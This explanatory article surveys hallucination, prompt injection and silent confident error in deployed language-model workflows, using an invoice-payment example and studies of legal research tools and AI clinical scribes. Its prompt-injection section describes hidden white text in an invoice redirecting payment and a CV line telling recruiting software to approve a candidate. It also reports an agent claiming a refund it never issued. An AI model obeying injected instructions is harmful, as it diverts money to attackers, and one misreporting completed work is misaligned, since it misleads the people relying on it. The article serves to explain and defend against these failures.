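# Hallucination, prompt injection and silent confident error in deployed language-model workflows

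## What do hallucination, prompt injection and silent confident error mean?

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar example. Organisations also build language models into routine work such as researching case law, drafting notes of medical consultations, pulling figures out of company filings, browsing the web and operating other software.

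Three kinds of failure recur in deployed language-model workflows. A *hallucination* is model output that is stated as fact but is false or unsupported by the model's sources. *Prompt injection* is an attack in which hostile text in the material a model reads takes over the model's behaviour. A *silent confident error* is a wrong result that looks correct, with nothing to alert the user or the software that handles it next. All three can occur when a model processes an ordinary document, such as an invoice.

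### An invoice on its way to payment

Suppose a furniture retailer in Dublin, which keeps its books in euros, buys lamps from a Danish maker. The maker emails a PDF invoice with a total of 48,000 Danish kroner, about €6,400. It has no purchase-order number, although the retailer did place an order. A line at the bottom shows a credit of 3,000 kroner for damaged lamps, and a sentence about late-payment fees mentions euros.

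The retailer's software passes the text of the PDF to a model with a list of fields to fill in, such as supplier, purchase-order number, currency and total. Real systems work in much the same way. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) describes one in which the model receives the invoice text and a fixed schema of fields, with instructions to leave a field empty if the invoice doesn't give its value.

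Apart from what it learned in training, the model works only from its *context window*, which holds the developer's standing instructions, the text of the invoice and whatever the model has written so far. *DUCTILE* (2026), a paper on language models in engineering analysis, describes how a model generates text. The model processes the whole window and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks one token, adds it to the window and repeats the process. A model bought from an outside company has no built-in knowledge of the retailer's suppliers or rules, so the window has to include this information.

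One route is *retrieval*. The software searches the retailer's documents, finds the payment policy's passage on invoices that match an open order and the payment terms in the lamp contract, and copies both into the window. Having a model answer from passages fetched this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

The other route is a *tool*, which is any software the model can call, such as a search, a database query or a bank transfer. The model only produces text. To look up the lamp maker, it writes the tool's name and the search terms in a prescribed format, and ordinary code then runs the query and adds the result to the window. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes this step as what turns a model into an *agent*, and repeats the developer Simon Willison's definition that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Here the goal is to pay an invoice. The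 lookup returns an approved supplier, a bank account and one open order for 48,000, and the agent's next call schedules the payment.

The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model. It assembles the context window, runs the model's tool calls within the permissions the user has granted, and passes the results back. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. When the model requests a payment, for example, no money moves unless the harness carries out the request.

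All of this is plausible. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes an accounts-payable system with separate functions for capturing invoices, validating them, proposing payments and executing them. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) tests agents on accountants' "three-way match", which compares an invoice with the purchase order and the record of goods received.

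### Four ways to get the invoice wrong

The page doesn't give a purchase-order number, so the model should leave the field empty or mark the value as not given, which is called *abstention*. If it instead writes PO-20417, in the retailer's usual format, it has fabricated the value. This is what most people mean by hallucination. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026) gives a banking example in which a model extracting the effective date of a loan agreement returns 1 January 2024, a date found nowhere in the document, instead of 15 March 2024. Pesaranghader and Li want the model to answer "Not Stated" when a field is missing or ambiguous.

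Other errors on the same invoice have a different relation to the source.

| Error | What goes wrong | On the lamp invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The output invents something absent from the sources | A purchase-order number that nobody issued |
| Misgrounding | The output cites a real source that does not support the statement | "Due in 14 days (contract, clause 7)", when clause 7 deals with delivery |
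| Omission | The output leaves out something the source contains and the task needed | No mention of the 3,000-kroner credit |
| Misreading | The information is in the source but comes out wrong | "48.000,00", in Danish punctuation, becomes 48 |

The differences matter most to whoever has to find the error. A text search of the invoice for PO-20417 exposes the fabrication in seconds. That kind of search doesn't catch misgrounding, because clause 7 exists, so somebody has to open the contract and read it. Misgrounding is a particular concern for lawyers. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) records that some vendors of legal research software have promised citations free of hallucination. Yet a citation can lead to a real case that does not support the sentence it follows. An omission is even harder to spot from the output, which contains no wrong statement to look up, so the checker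 has to start from the invoice and look for what is missing.

Even these narrower terms have no settled usage. Pesaranghader and Li use "hallucinations of omission" for cases where a model lacks information and makes up an answer instead of indicating the gap. Under the table's definitions, these cases are fabrications.

### Where authors draw the line

The broad definition of hallucination, as false or unsupported content stated as fact, is one of several. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the meaning has changed. Machine translation researchers first used the word for translations unrelated to the original text. In work on summaries, it came to cover anything the source document did not support, even if true. Later authors applied it to false statements about the world, and more recently to actions by agents that do not fit their instructions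 or surroundings.

These meanings can conflict over a single answer. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model reads a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it answers that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

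Researchers also disagree about whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to reserve the word for confident errors and count "I am not sure, but maybe" separately, because a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check it. In their audit of papers with "hallucination" in the title, only a minority defined the term this way. Researchers also differ on whether to include misreading. Pelgrom and Grahn, in *Different Hallucinations calls for Different Solutions*, include failures to find or present the requested information among the mistakes they sort, so the "hallucinations" in their title cover a garbled total. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) puts fabricated evidence, misread tool output and errors of units or arithmetic in separate categories.

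The choice changes the count. Imagine that the model fills in ten fields for the lamp invoice and that four of them deserve a second look:

- the purchase-order number is invented;
- the currency is wrong, because the model took it from the sentence about late fees;
- the supplier's tax number is correct, but appears nowhere on the invoice;
- the delivery date is wrong, and the model has marked it "uncertain".

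The number of hallucinations in the same model output depends on the definition. An author who counts only false inventions finds one. Kim and colleagues' rule gives two, the order number and the currency. An author who requires support from the source also counts the tax number, which makes three, and one who also ignores the hedge on the delivery date counts four. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that a comparison of published results across benchmarks is partly a comparison of definitions.

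The broad definition is probably safer for a finance department. If a tax number of unknown origin is correct, it is correct only by luck, and an auditor will want to know where it came from. Liu and colleagues' formal definition is narrower on this point. It labels each claim true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the output a hallucination. A statement that the available evidence cannot settle therefore doesn't count as a hallucination, whereas under the broad definition it does, because it is unsupported.

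The error rate also depends on the unit counted. The *claim-level rate* is the share of individual statements that are wrong or unsupported, which is three in ten for this record on the source-based count. The *answer-level rate* is the share of whole answers or documents that contain at least one such statement, so it is usually higher for the same output.

### Text that gives orders

Now suppose a criminal breaks into the lamp maker's mailbox and alters the PDF before it goes out. Between two lines of the invoice, the criminal adds a sentence in white letters on a white background, instructing any system that processes the document to replace the supplier's bank account with a new one before paying. A person who opens the file sees nothing odd, but the program that converts the PDF to text may pick up the white letters too, and the sentence then enters the model's context window. If the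 model treats it as an instruction, the agent edits the supplier's record and sends the money to the criminal.

In *indirect prompt injection*, an outsider places instructions in content that a model will read, such as a web page, email or file. In direct prompt injection, the attacker enters them into the model's own input box. David C's blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve the candidate for interview. Applications are vulnerable because, as *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) explains, developers combine their own instructions with third-party material in one stretch of natural language, without a reliable way to keep the two apart.

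Prompt injection is a different problem from hallucination, and better accuracy does not fix it. If a criminal has put their account number in an invoice, a model that copies the invoice perfectly will copy that number too. The harm comes from following instructions in the text, and it also depends on what the agent can do.

*GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test scenario very similar to this one, built around an open-source banking assistant. Outsiders can submit invoices, and a user asks the assistant for help paying one that contains a hostile note meant to redirect the money. The attack counts as successful only if a new payment to the attacker leaves the account, not if the assistant merely proposes one. Every *attack success rate*, the share of attempts or scenarios in which the attacker reaches the goal, depends on a definition like this. A looser goal, such as getting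 the assistant to select the wrong payee, would produce a higher rate from the same runs.

### Errors that look like results

In the example of the honest invoice with the misread currency, the model has entered 48,000 as the total and EUR as the currency. The harness checks that the total is a number and that the currency is a valid three-letter code, and both are. The supplier lookup finds an approved supplier. The retailer recorded the open order in the supplier's currency, but the matching step compares only the figures, which are both 48,000. The payment policy lets matched invoices through without a manager's signature. The bank receives a valid instruction for €48,000 and carries it out, so the retailer overpays by more than €41,000.

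No step crashed or raised a warning, and each did what its programmer intended. Ambiguous currency units, such as a heading that means "thousands of rupiah", are a known source of errors of magnitude, according to *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026). *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of extraction from PDFs, notes that output can satisfy every rule of the required format and still hold the wrong values.

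Related work uses several names for this kind of error. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes silent failures in data work that "look like normal completions", such as a database query that runs without an error message but groups the figures by the wrong key. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studies "false success", in which an agent reports that it has issued a refund but the database has no record of one. If the agent had crashed, refused or handed the case to a human, the customer would have known that the matter was still open.

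Hallucination and prompt injection are causes of error, while "silent" describes an error that goes unnoticed in the workflow. The same mistake can be caught in one workflow and missed in another. If the retailer's order system looks up PO-20417 and finds no such order, the fabricated number goes no further and a clerk loses a few minutes. If PO-20417 happens to be a real order for something else, or if no step looks it up, the number goes into the accounts. One incident can be both a hallucination and a silent confident error, so adding up the rates of the three failures could count some incidents more than once.

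A silent error can also begin outside the model. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) describes a catalogue service that receives a query with two conditions, ignores one because its name is slightly wrong, and returns a count with the status code for success. The agent copies the count correctly and so reports a wrong number. In a worked example in *TRACE* (2026), an agent follows a company's written procedure for a $45,000 invoice and skips a review by the procurement department. The agent had every reason to follow the procedure, but it was out of date, and current policy required the review.

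A silent error can also cause a hallucination. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports a case from a personal-assistant system that Wu operates. Because of a logging fault, the system saved a web error page in place of the day's news signals. Given these error messages, the model wrote a fluent industry analysis of a platform crisis that had not happened, and the system delivered it as a routine digest. Wu calls this failing "plausibly" and treats it as a fault of the whole system, since the model did what it normally does with the text it is given.

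An injected instruction can also cause an error that goes unnoticed. Once the agent has replaced the lamp maker's bank details, the payment goes to the new account on file, the amount matches the order, and the confirmation is accurate. The retailer may not learn of the problem until the lamp maker asks why it hasn't been paid.

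## How often do legal research tools get the law wrong?

An AI legal research tool takes a question in ordinary language, searches a collection of cases and statutes, and writes an answer with citations. In spring 2024, Magesh and Surani tested three commercial tools on deliberately hard questions and found false or wrongly sourced statements in 17% to 33% of responses. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested eight experimental systems and found at least one unsupported claim in 8% to 48% of answers, depending on the system and the body of law. The two teams counted different things, so the ranges can't be compared. Neither range gives the error rate a law firm would see with a current product.

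### Where the search and the model go wrong

All of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation. The search can miss the passage that answers the question, or return one that looks relevant but does not apply. Even with the right passage in its context window, the model can misdescribe it.

Magesh and Surani found examples of each. One bar-exam question was whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. The answer depends on negligence law, but a Thomson Reuters tool retrieved material about motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases. A lawyer would identify the legal issue before searching, but the tool probably didn't.

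Most search software ranks passages by how closely their text resembles the question. In law, a passage also has to come from the right court, place and period. When asked about abortion cases, LexisNexis's tool gave the "undue burden" standard, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. The tool cited a real case that was still good law, but relied on that case's description of an older decision.

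Westlaw's tool made the third kind of mistake with a case about the online game Second Life. It reported that the court had recognised players' intellectual property in what they created, but the passage described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

Retrieval also changes what a hallucination looks like. A model without retrieval produces case names from patterns learned in training, so it may give a plausible name that belongs to no case. Retrieval puts real names and citation numbers in the context window for the model to copy, but the model still generates the sentence that the citation is meant to support. Magesh and Surani asked LexisNexis's tool for notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It answered with *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that another judge had decided. The search had probably matched "Luther" to the plaintiff's surname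 and also matched the common word "judge".

### The 2024 test of Lexis and Westlaw

Magesh and Surani assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the questions that got bad answers. Eighty were general research questions, 70 were about law that varies by place or had changed, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of those 22 was a request for a case establishing that a pedestrian commits theft by absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels.

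The researchers graded every response by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support a key statement. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader independently marked 48 responses and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
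|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, without retrieval and told it not to hedge unless necessary. It hallucinated more often than any of the three legal tools. Part of the legal tools' advantage came from giving fewer direct answers. When Westlaw and Practical Law answered directly, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

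The two main products also failed in different ways. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often after the search had found useful material. According to one Westlaw answer, the Nebraska Supreme Court reversed the US Supreme Court on a question of federal law, which no state court can do. Westlaw's tool also sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and Surani suspect that the software was suppressing citations to cases flagged as bad law, which would leave lawyers without a link for checking the statements most likely to be wrong.

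The vendors disputed the results. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports that the first version of the study covered Practical Law but not Westlaw's main research tool, because Thomson Reuters had denied the researchers access. In a statement published by LawNext, Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law is a library of guides and templates, not meant for researching primary law. Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker asked Westlaw one of the failed questions, why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case *Obergefell*, and Westlaw correctly replied that she had not.

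Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to Westlaw, and they ran the full set of questions on it in late May 2024. Its hallucination rate was 33%, as shown in the table, about twice that of the product the company had said was the wrong one to test. The company replied that its internal testing showed a lower rate, according to Legal Tech News' *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates on Westlaw AI* (2024).

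LexisNexis also reported a much lower rate from its own analysis. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the researchers had used a wider definition of hallucination and that a late-April upgrade had addressed many of the problems. His point about definitions has some merit, but a lawyer relying on an answer needs more than links to real documents.

The choice of questions is a better reason for caution. Magesh and Surani chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had eliminated hallucination, as some marketing suggested. They state that their figures do not estimate the hallucination rate in everyday use.

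The products have also changed. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study predates LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. The 2024 percentages therefore don't apply to the current products. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a US appeals court found false quotations in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, but one brief can't establish a rate. Measuring the rate would take a new independent test of the same kind. The 2026 study by Das and colleagues isn't one, because they built their own systems.

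### Eight systems on European law

Das and colleagues combined two search methods with four models. BM25 matches keywords, while E5 finds passages with a similar meaning. The models were GPT-4, GPT-5, and two smaller models that anyone can download, Llama-3.1-8B and Mixtral-8x7B. GPT-5, the newest of them, is no longer current.

The 317 questions come from *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, a companion paper by the same team (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026). Of these, 149 are in English and concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The other 168 are in French and concern Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 drafted the questions and reference answers, and one legal expert checked them. For each question, the model received ten passages of up to 600 tokens. Software then split the answer into single factual claims and tested whether other texts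 supported them.

As a further check, an outside legal expert wrote 142 new questions, half on each body of law, and the team tested six of the systems on them. The table gives the answer-level rates.

| Search and model | GDPR, benchmark | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, benchmark | Civil code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama | 29.5% | 42.3% | 45.8% | 40.8% |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 20.1% | not tested | 41.1% | not tested |
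| BM25 + GPT-4 | 30.9% | 18.3% | 15.5% | 9.9% |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Llama | 48.3% | 25.4% | 32.1% | 33.8% |
| E5 + Mixtral | 21.5% | not tested | 13.7% | not tested |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 20.1% | 4.2% | 9.5% | 8.5% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2% | 18.3% | 22.0% | 25.4% |

Das and colleagues conclude that the systems' rankings carry over from the benchmark to the expert's questions, but this holds only loosely. BM25 with GPT-5, which they single out as the most robust system, had the lowest rate on the civil code in the benchmark, but its rate on the expert's civil code questions was 33.8%, level with one of the Llama systems. GPT-4 with E5 has a better claim to being the most robust, since it had the lowest rate on both sets of expert questions and was at or near the lowest on the benchmark.

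The high civil-code rates for Llama and Mixtral with BM25 also call for caution, because these models seem to have worked from worse passages than GPT-5. BM25 is a keyword search, so it should return the same passages whichever model reads them. But in the companion paper, the passages for Llama and Mixtral contained only about 65% of the points in the reference answers, compared with about 91% for GPT-5 with the same search. The table therefore probably exaggerates how much of the difference is due to the models themselves.

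That problem may also distort the results by type of user. The benchmark assigns each question to a legal expert, a civil officer or a citizen, and the data don't support a general rule that lay questions produce more hallucinations. With BM25 and Llama on the civil code, the answer-level rate was 26% for experts' questions and 80% for citizens'. But with E5 and the same model, it was 36% for experts' questions and 23% for citizens'. GPT-5 with BM25 also did better on citizens' questions than on experts'.

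These results don't show that lay users are safe, either. A typical "citizen" question asks for the minimum age at which a child can validly consent to data processing, which is a well-formed legal question. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) argues that legal benchmarks generally test models on material that a lawyer has already organized. People representing themselves often leave out an important fact or bury it in a long story. When Lou and Shin degraded exam questions in ways typical of such users, three models performed worse.

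#### False premises

Some questions in the benchmark assume a rule that does not exist. One asks how the GDPR requires organisations to submit their assessments to a public registry, but the GDPR has no such requirement. A system should reject the false assumption, but many of those tested based their answers on it.

The benchmark has only 13 false-premise questions, too few to conclude much from. The expert's set has 26 on the GDPR alone, where all six systems had a higher answer-level rate on false premises than on general research. For GPT-5 with BM25, the rates were 30.8% and 15.6%. GPT-4 with E5 had only three flagged answers on the GDPR, all to false-premise questions. The pattern was weaker on the civil code, where GPT-4 with either search method did slightly better on false premises than on general research.

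Magesh and Surani found the reverse in 2024. The commercial tools were more accurate on questions with false premises than on any other kind. Scoring may explain part of the difference, because for these questions only, the researchers counted a refusal as correct if the tool said it had found no relevant sources. The commercial tools may also have been better at correcting users, and we can't tell from the two studies which explanation matters more.

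### What the software counted as a hallucination

Das and colleagues also report strict hallucination rates. They count a claim as an ordinary hallucination if the evidence contradicts it or fails to support it, and as a strict one only if the evidence contradicts it. The strict rate should therefore never be higher than the ordinary rate, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict rate is 6.1% of claims and the ordinary rate is 1.2%.

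The companion paper reports the same ordinary figures under a narrower definition, which counts a claim only if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supports it. If the search returns a rule that does not apply and the model repeats it accurately, the ordinary rate leaves the claim out because a passage supports it, even though it is the wrong answer to the question. The strict rate could include the same claim if it compares claims with the reference answer alone. This would explain the odd result, but neither paper specifies the text used for the strict comparison.

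Another weakness of the strict rates is that the checking software is often wrong about contradictions, so small differences in the rates mean little. When Das and colleagues tested the software against their legal expert's labels, it found only one of seven real contradictions among the GDPR claims, and about 97% of its contradiction warnings were false alarms. It did better on the civil code, where it found a third of the contradictions and about a quarter of its warnings were right.

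Under the narrower definition, the ordinary rates can also leave out legal errors. On the GDPR, the reference answers supported only about half of the claims from GPT-5 with BM25. Retrieved passages supported nearly all the rest, so those claims did not count as hallucinations. Many were presumably true details that a short reference answer would leave out. Others could have been accurate statements of the wrong rule, which Magesh and Surani's human graders would have marked as errors. The published rates do not separate these two kinds of claim.

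### How a 1.5% error rate affects a fifth of answers

On the GDPR, GPT-5 with BM25 had the lowest claim-level rate of the eight systems, at 1.5%, but its long answers averaged 17.9 claims each. Lawyers receive whole answers, so the answer-level rate is closer to what they experience.

If each claim has a probability *p* of being unsupported, and errors occur independently, then an answer with *n* claims is free of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of answers with at least one is

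1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − 0.985^17.9 ≈ 24%.

Das and colleagues found flagged claims in 30 of 149 answers, or 20.1%. The software flagged 51 claims in total, but they affected only 30 answers because the errors clustered. Fifteen answers had one flagged claim each, and the other 15 shared the remaining 36.

Errors cluster within answers more than the gap between the predicted 24% and the actual 20% suggests. The 1.5% claim-level rate averages the rates of individual answers, so short answers count as much as long ones. Pooling the claims gives 51 errors in roughly 2,670, or 1.9%, and at that rate independent errors would affect about 29% of answers. The clustering is stronger for Llama with BM25, which had a claim-level rate of 17.9% on the civil code at 6.1 claims an answer. Independent errors at that rate would affect 70% of answers, but the actual figure was 45.8%.

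One likely cause of this clustering is that all the claims in an answer draw on the same ten passages, so a bad search can spoil several at once. Answers also vary greatly in length, and the longest have more room for errors. Because unsupported claims cluster, more answers are free of them than the claim-level rate implies, but a lawyer who finds one has good reason to check the rest of the answer.

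Answer length also complicates comparisons between systems. Mixtral with E5 had a claim-level rate of 4.7% on the GDPR, three times that of GPT-5 with BM25. But it made only six claims per answer, and its answer-level rate of 21.5% was almost the same as GPT-5's. A vendor could therefore truthfully advertise a claim-level error rate below 2% for a tool that makes an unsupported claim in about one in five answers. Magesh and Surani suggest that length had a similar effect for Westlaw, whose responses averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

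### Precedents are harder than statutes

The GDPR and the civil code are legislation, whereas many of the 2024 questions depended on court decisions. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar* (Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada, 2026) compared the two kinds of source directly. The researchers gave 21 essay questions from Japan's bar exam to GPT-4o, o3 and Claude 3 Opus, none of which had a search tool, and used three versions of the prompt, for a total of 189 answers.

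A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent. A mention counted as false if its name or number matched no real source, or if the quoted content contradicted the original. Of the 2,575 mentions of statutes, 14.8% were false, as were 66.9% of the 441 mentions of precedents.

OpenAI's o3 strongly affects these totals because it cited far more sources than the other models and produced about 80% of all the false mentions, so 66.9% is not a typical rate for language models. Choi and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge of precedents is less reliable than their knowledge of statutes.

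One version of the prompt included the text of the relevant statutes, as if a perfect search had retrieved them. Adding the statutes to the same prompt reduced the share of false mentions from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus and from 30.8% to 22.8% for o3, but only from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o. Even with the right statutes in the prompt, all three models still cited nonexistent law or misquoted real law.

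## How often are AI-written clinical notes wrong?

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinician's note. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial scribes and found at least one confirmed error in 31.3% of the notes. They then had a model review a sample of the same notes, and it found errors in 27.8% of them under strict instructions and 96.5% under lenient ones.

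### From conversation to signed note

The clinician switches the AI scribe on at the start of the visit. Speech-recognition software produces a transcript, and a language model condenses it into a note. The note usually has four parts: what the patient reports, what the clinician observes or measures, the clinician's assessment, and the plan. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025) tested six products, and nearly all took about a minute to write up a 15-minute visit. The clinician then corrects the draft and signs it, which makes it part of the patient's medical record.

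Errors can enter at each step. One scribe in Fox and colleagues' test replaced Cetraben, a skin cream, with cetirizine, an antihistamine with a similar name, probably because of a speech-recognition error. A scribe can also attach a statement to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a draft that listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's.

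The model can make mistakes even with an accurate transcript. In one test, a product called Scribe A generated notes from written transcripts rather than audio. In one consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a brace, but the note read "Thumb spica applied" (a spica is a type of splint).

Missing information also causes errors. Some scribes, such as Suki, take details from the patient's existing record (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*). A scribe without access to the record has to get the patient's name and sex from the conversation or leave them blank.

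### Errors in 565 notes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through the three products, although two of the products were each missing one. Of the consultations, 57 were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. Scribe A produced two notes per consultation, in different templates, which brought the total to 565 notes.

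Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, searched every note twelve times. Eleven searches each looked for one kind of error, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The searches produced 13,678 candidate errors, and the model rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both checked each of these against the full note and transcript, and were told to reject a candidate if they could reasonably defend the note. A third model settled disagreements.

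The reviewers confirmed 618 candidates in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the notes (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). Because several searches could report the same mistake, Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 candidates represent about 265 separate errors.

The rates for the three products were 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. These rates can't be used to rank the products, because Scribe A, which had the lowest rate, received transcripts while the other two worked from audio. The researchers planted traps in 30 of the scenarios they wrote, but these did not inflate the overall rate, which would rise to about 37% if all the scenarios they wrote were excluded.

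The five largest groups of errors were these:

| Kind of error | Findings | Separate errors (estimate) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | The note gives half the paracetamol dose that the clinician prescribed |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | A patient whose name is inaudible becomes "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | The clinician suggests gastroenteritis, but the note has only the advice that followed |
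| Invented calendar date | 44 | 20 | "Yesterday" becomes 9 August 2026 |
| Patient's account written up as a physical examination | 42 | 13 | The note of a telephone call contains examination findings |

The examination errors came from ten remote consultations and two of the three products. In one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. The note still had a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash. Another doctor reading it later would assume somebody had looked at the rash.

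#### How far to trust the count

Fox, a physician, reviewed 30 candidates without knowing which ones the models had confirmed, and accepted 20 of the 21 confirmed errors. A clinician with no other involvement in the study accepted all 12 in a separate sample. But the two also accepted all 13 candidates in their samples that the models had rejected. The models may have rejected real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree when shown a suspected mistake. Including deliberately false candidates would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the samples contained none.

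Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest. They did the work at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output, so they stand to gain if buyers worry about error rates and how to measure them. They did not use Composo's products in the study, and they published their prompts and all 618 findings. But they did not name the three scribes or publish the notes, so nobody can check the figures for a particular product.

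The test was also harder than some real deployments, because none of the products had access to a patient record. Leaving out invented names and sexes lowers the rate from 31.3% to 27.3%, and also leaving out invented dates lowers it to 24.8%. The last figure still isn't an estimate for a scribe connected to patient records, because a record might prevent other errors, such as a wrong medication list, and could cause new ones where it disagrees with the conversation.

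The missing record doesn't excuse the inventions, however, because a scribe that can't hear a name can abstain.

### Same notes, different instructions

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their result depended on the reviewer. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors in 115 of the notes again, using the same evidence. This time, they told it to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the note corrected, even if the problem was minor or arguable.

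| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates confirmed | Notes with at least one confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third model settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The new instruction alone raised the share of candidate errors confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. The sampled notes had about 11 candidates each, so a reviewer who confirms four in five will find something wrong with almost every note. Results also varied by model. Under the strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did.

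The lenient reviewer confirmed every candidate error that the strict panel had confirmed, plus 889 more, so the two standards differ only in how strict they are. The difference is clearest for facts placed under the wrong heading, where the strict panel confirmed 4.3% of candidates and the lenient reviewer confirmed 88.5%. A misplaced fact is easy to defend as harmless, though a careful colleague would still move it.

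The lenient standard is closer to measuring the share of notes that need some editing, while the strict one is closer to measuring the share with an error that is hard to excuse. Neither gives the true error rate, but a hospital might want either figure. A vendor's percentage is of little use to the hospital without the rules for what counted as an error.

Comparisons between products also depend on the standard. Under the strict panel, the share of candidates confirmed was 4.5 times as high for the worst product as for the best. Under the lenient instruction, it was 1.2 times as high, and the two worst products swapped ranks. Two vendors' figures are therefore comparable only if the same reviewer applied the same rules to both.

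Vachhani and colleagues, a vendor's research team cited by Fox and colleagues, found the same effect. Their flagged rate on one set of notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when they counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. Different standards may also explain part of the range in published hallucination rates for medical summaries, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* puts at 1.47% to 61.6%.

### Rates per sentence and per note

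The 1.47% figure comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and the first prompts they tested came from the company's own product. They ran 18 experiments of 25 consultations each, mostly to compare ways of instructing GPT-4, which is now several generations old. Two doctors checked each note sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

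The doctors marked 191 of 12,999 note sentences (1.47%) as hallucinated and 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences (3.45%) as wrongly omitted. These percentages are not directly comparable with Fox and colleagues' 31.3%, which is a share of notes rather than sentences.

The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, about 35% of notes would contain at least one, by the same formula as for the legal answers. The true share was probably lower, because the errors clustered here too. One experiment, in which GPT-4 extracted a list of facts and then wrote the note from that list, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. The average therefore mixes results from good and bad prompts and doesn't describe a product that anyone would use. The omission rate looks low partly because a transcript contains greetings and small talk that no clinician would record,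 but it amounts to almost four omitted sentences per note.

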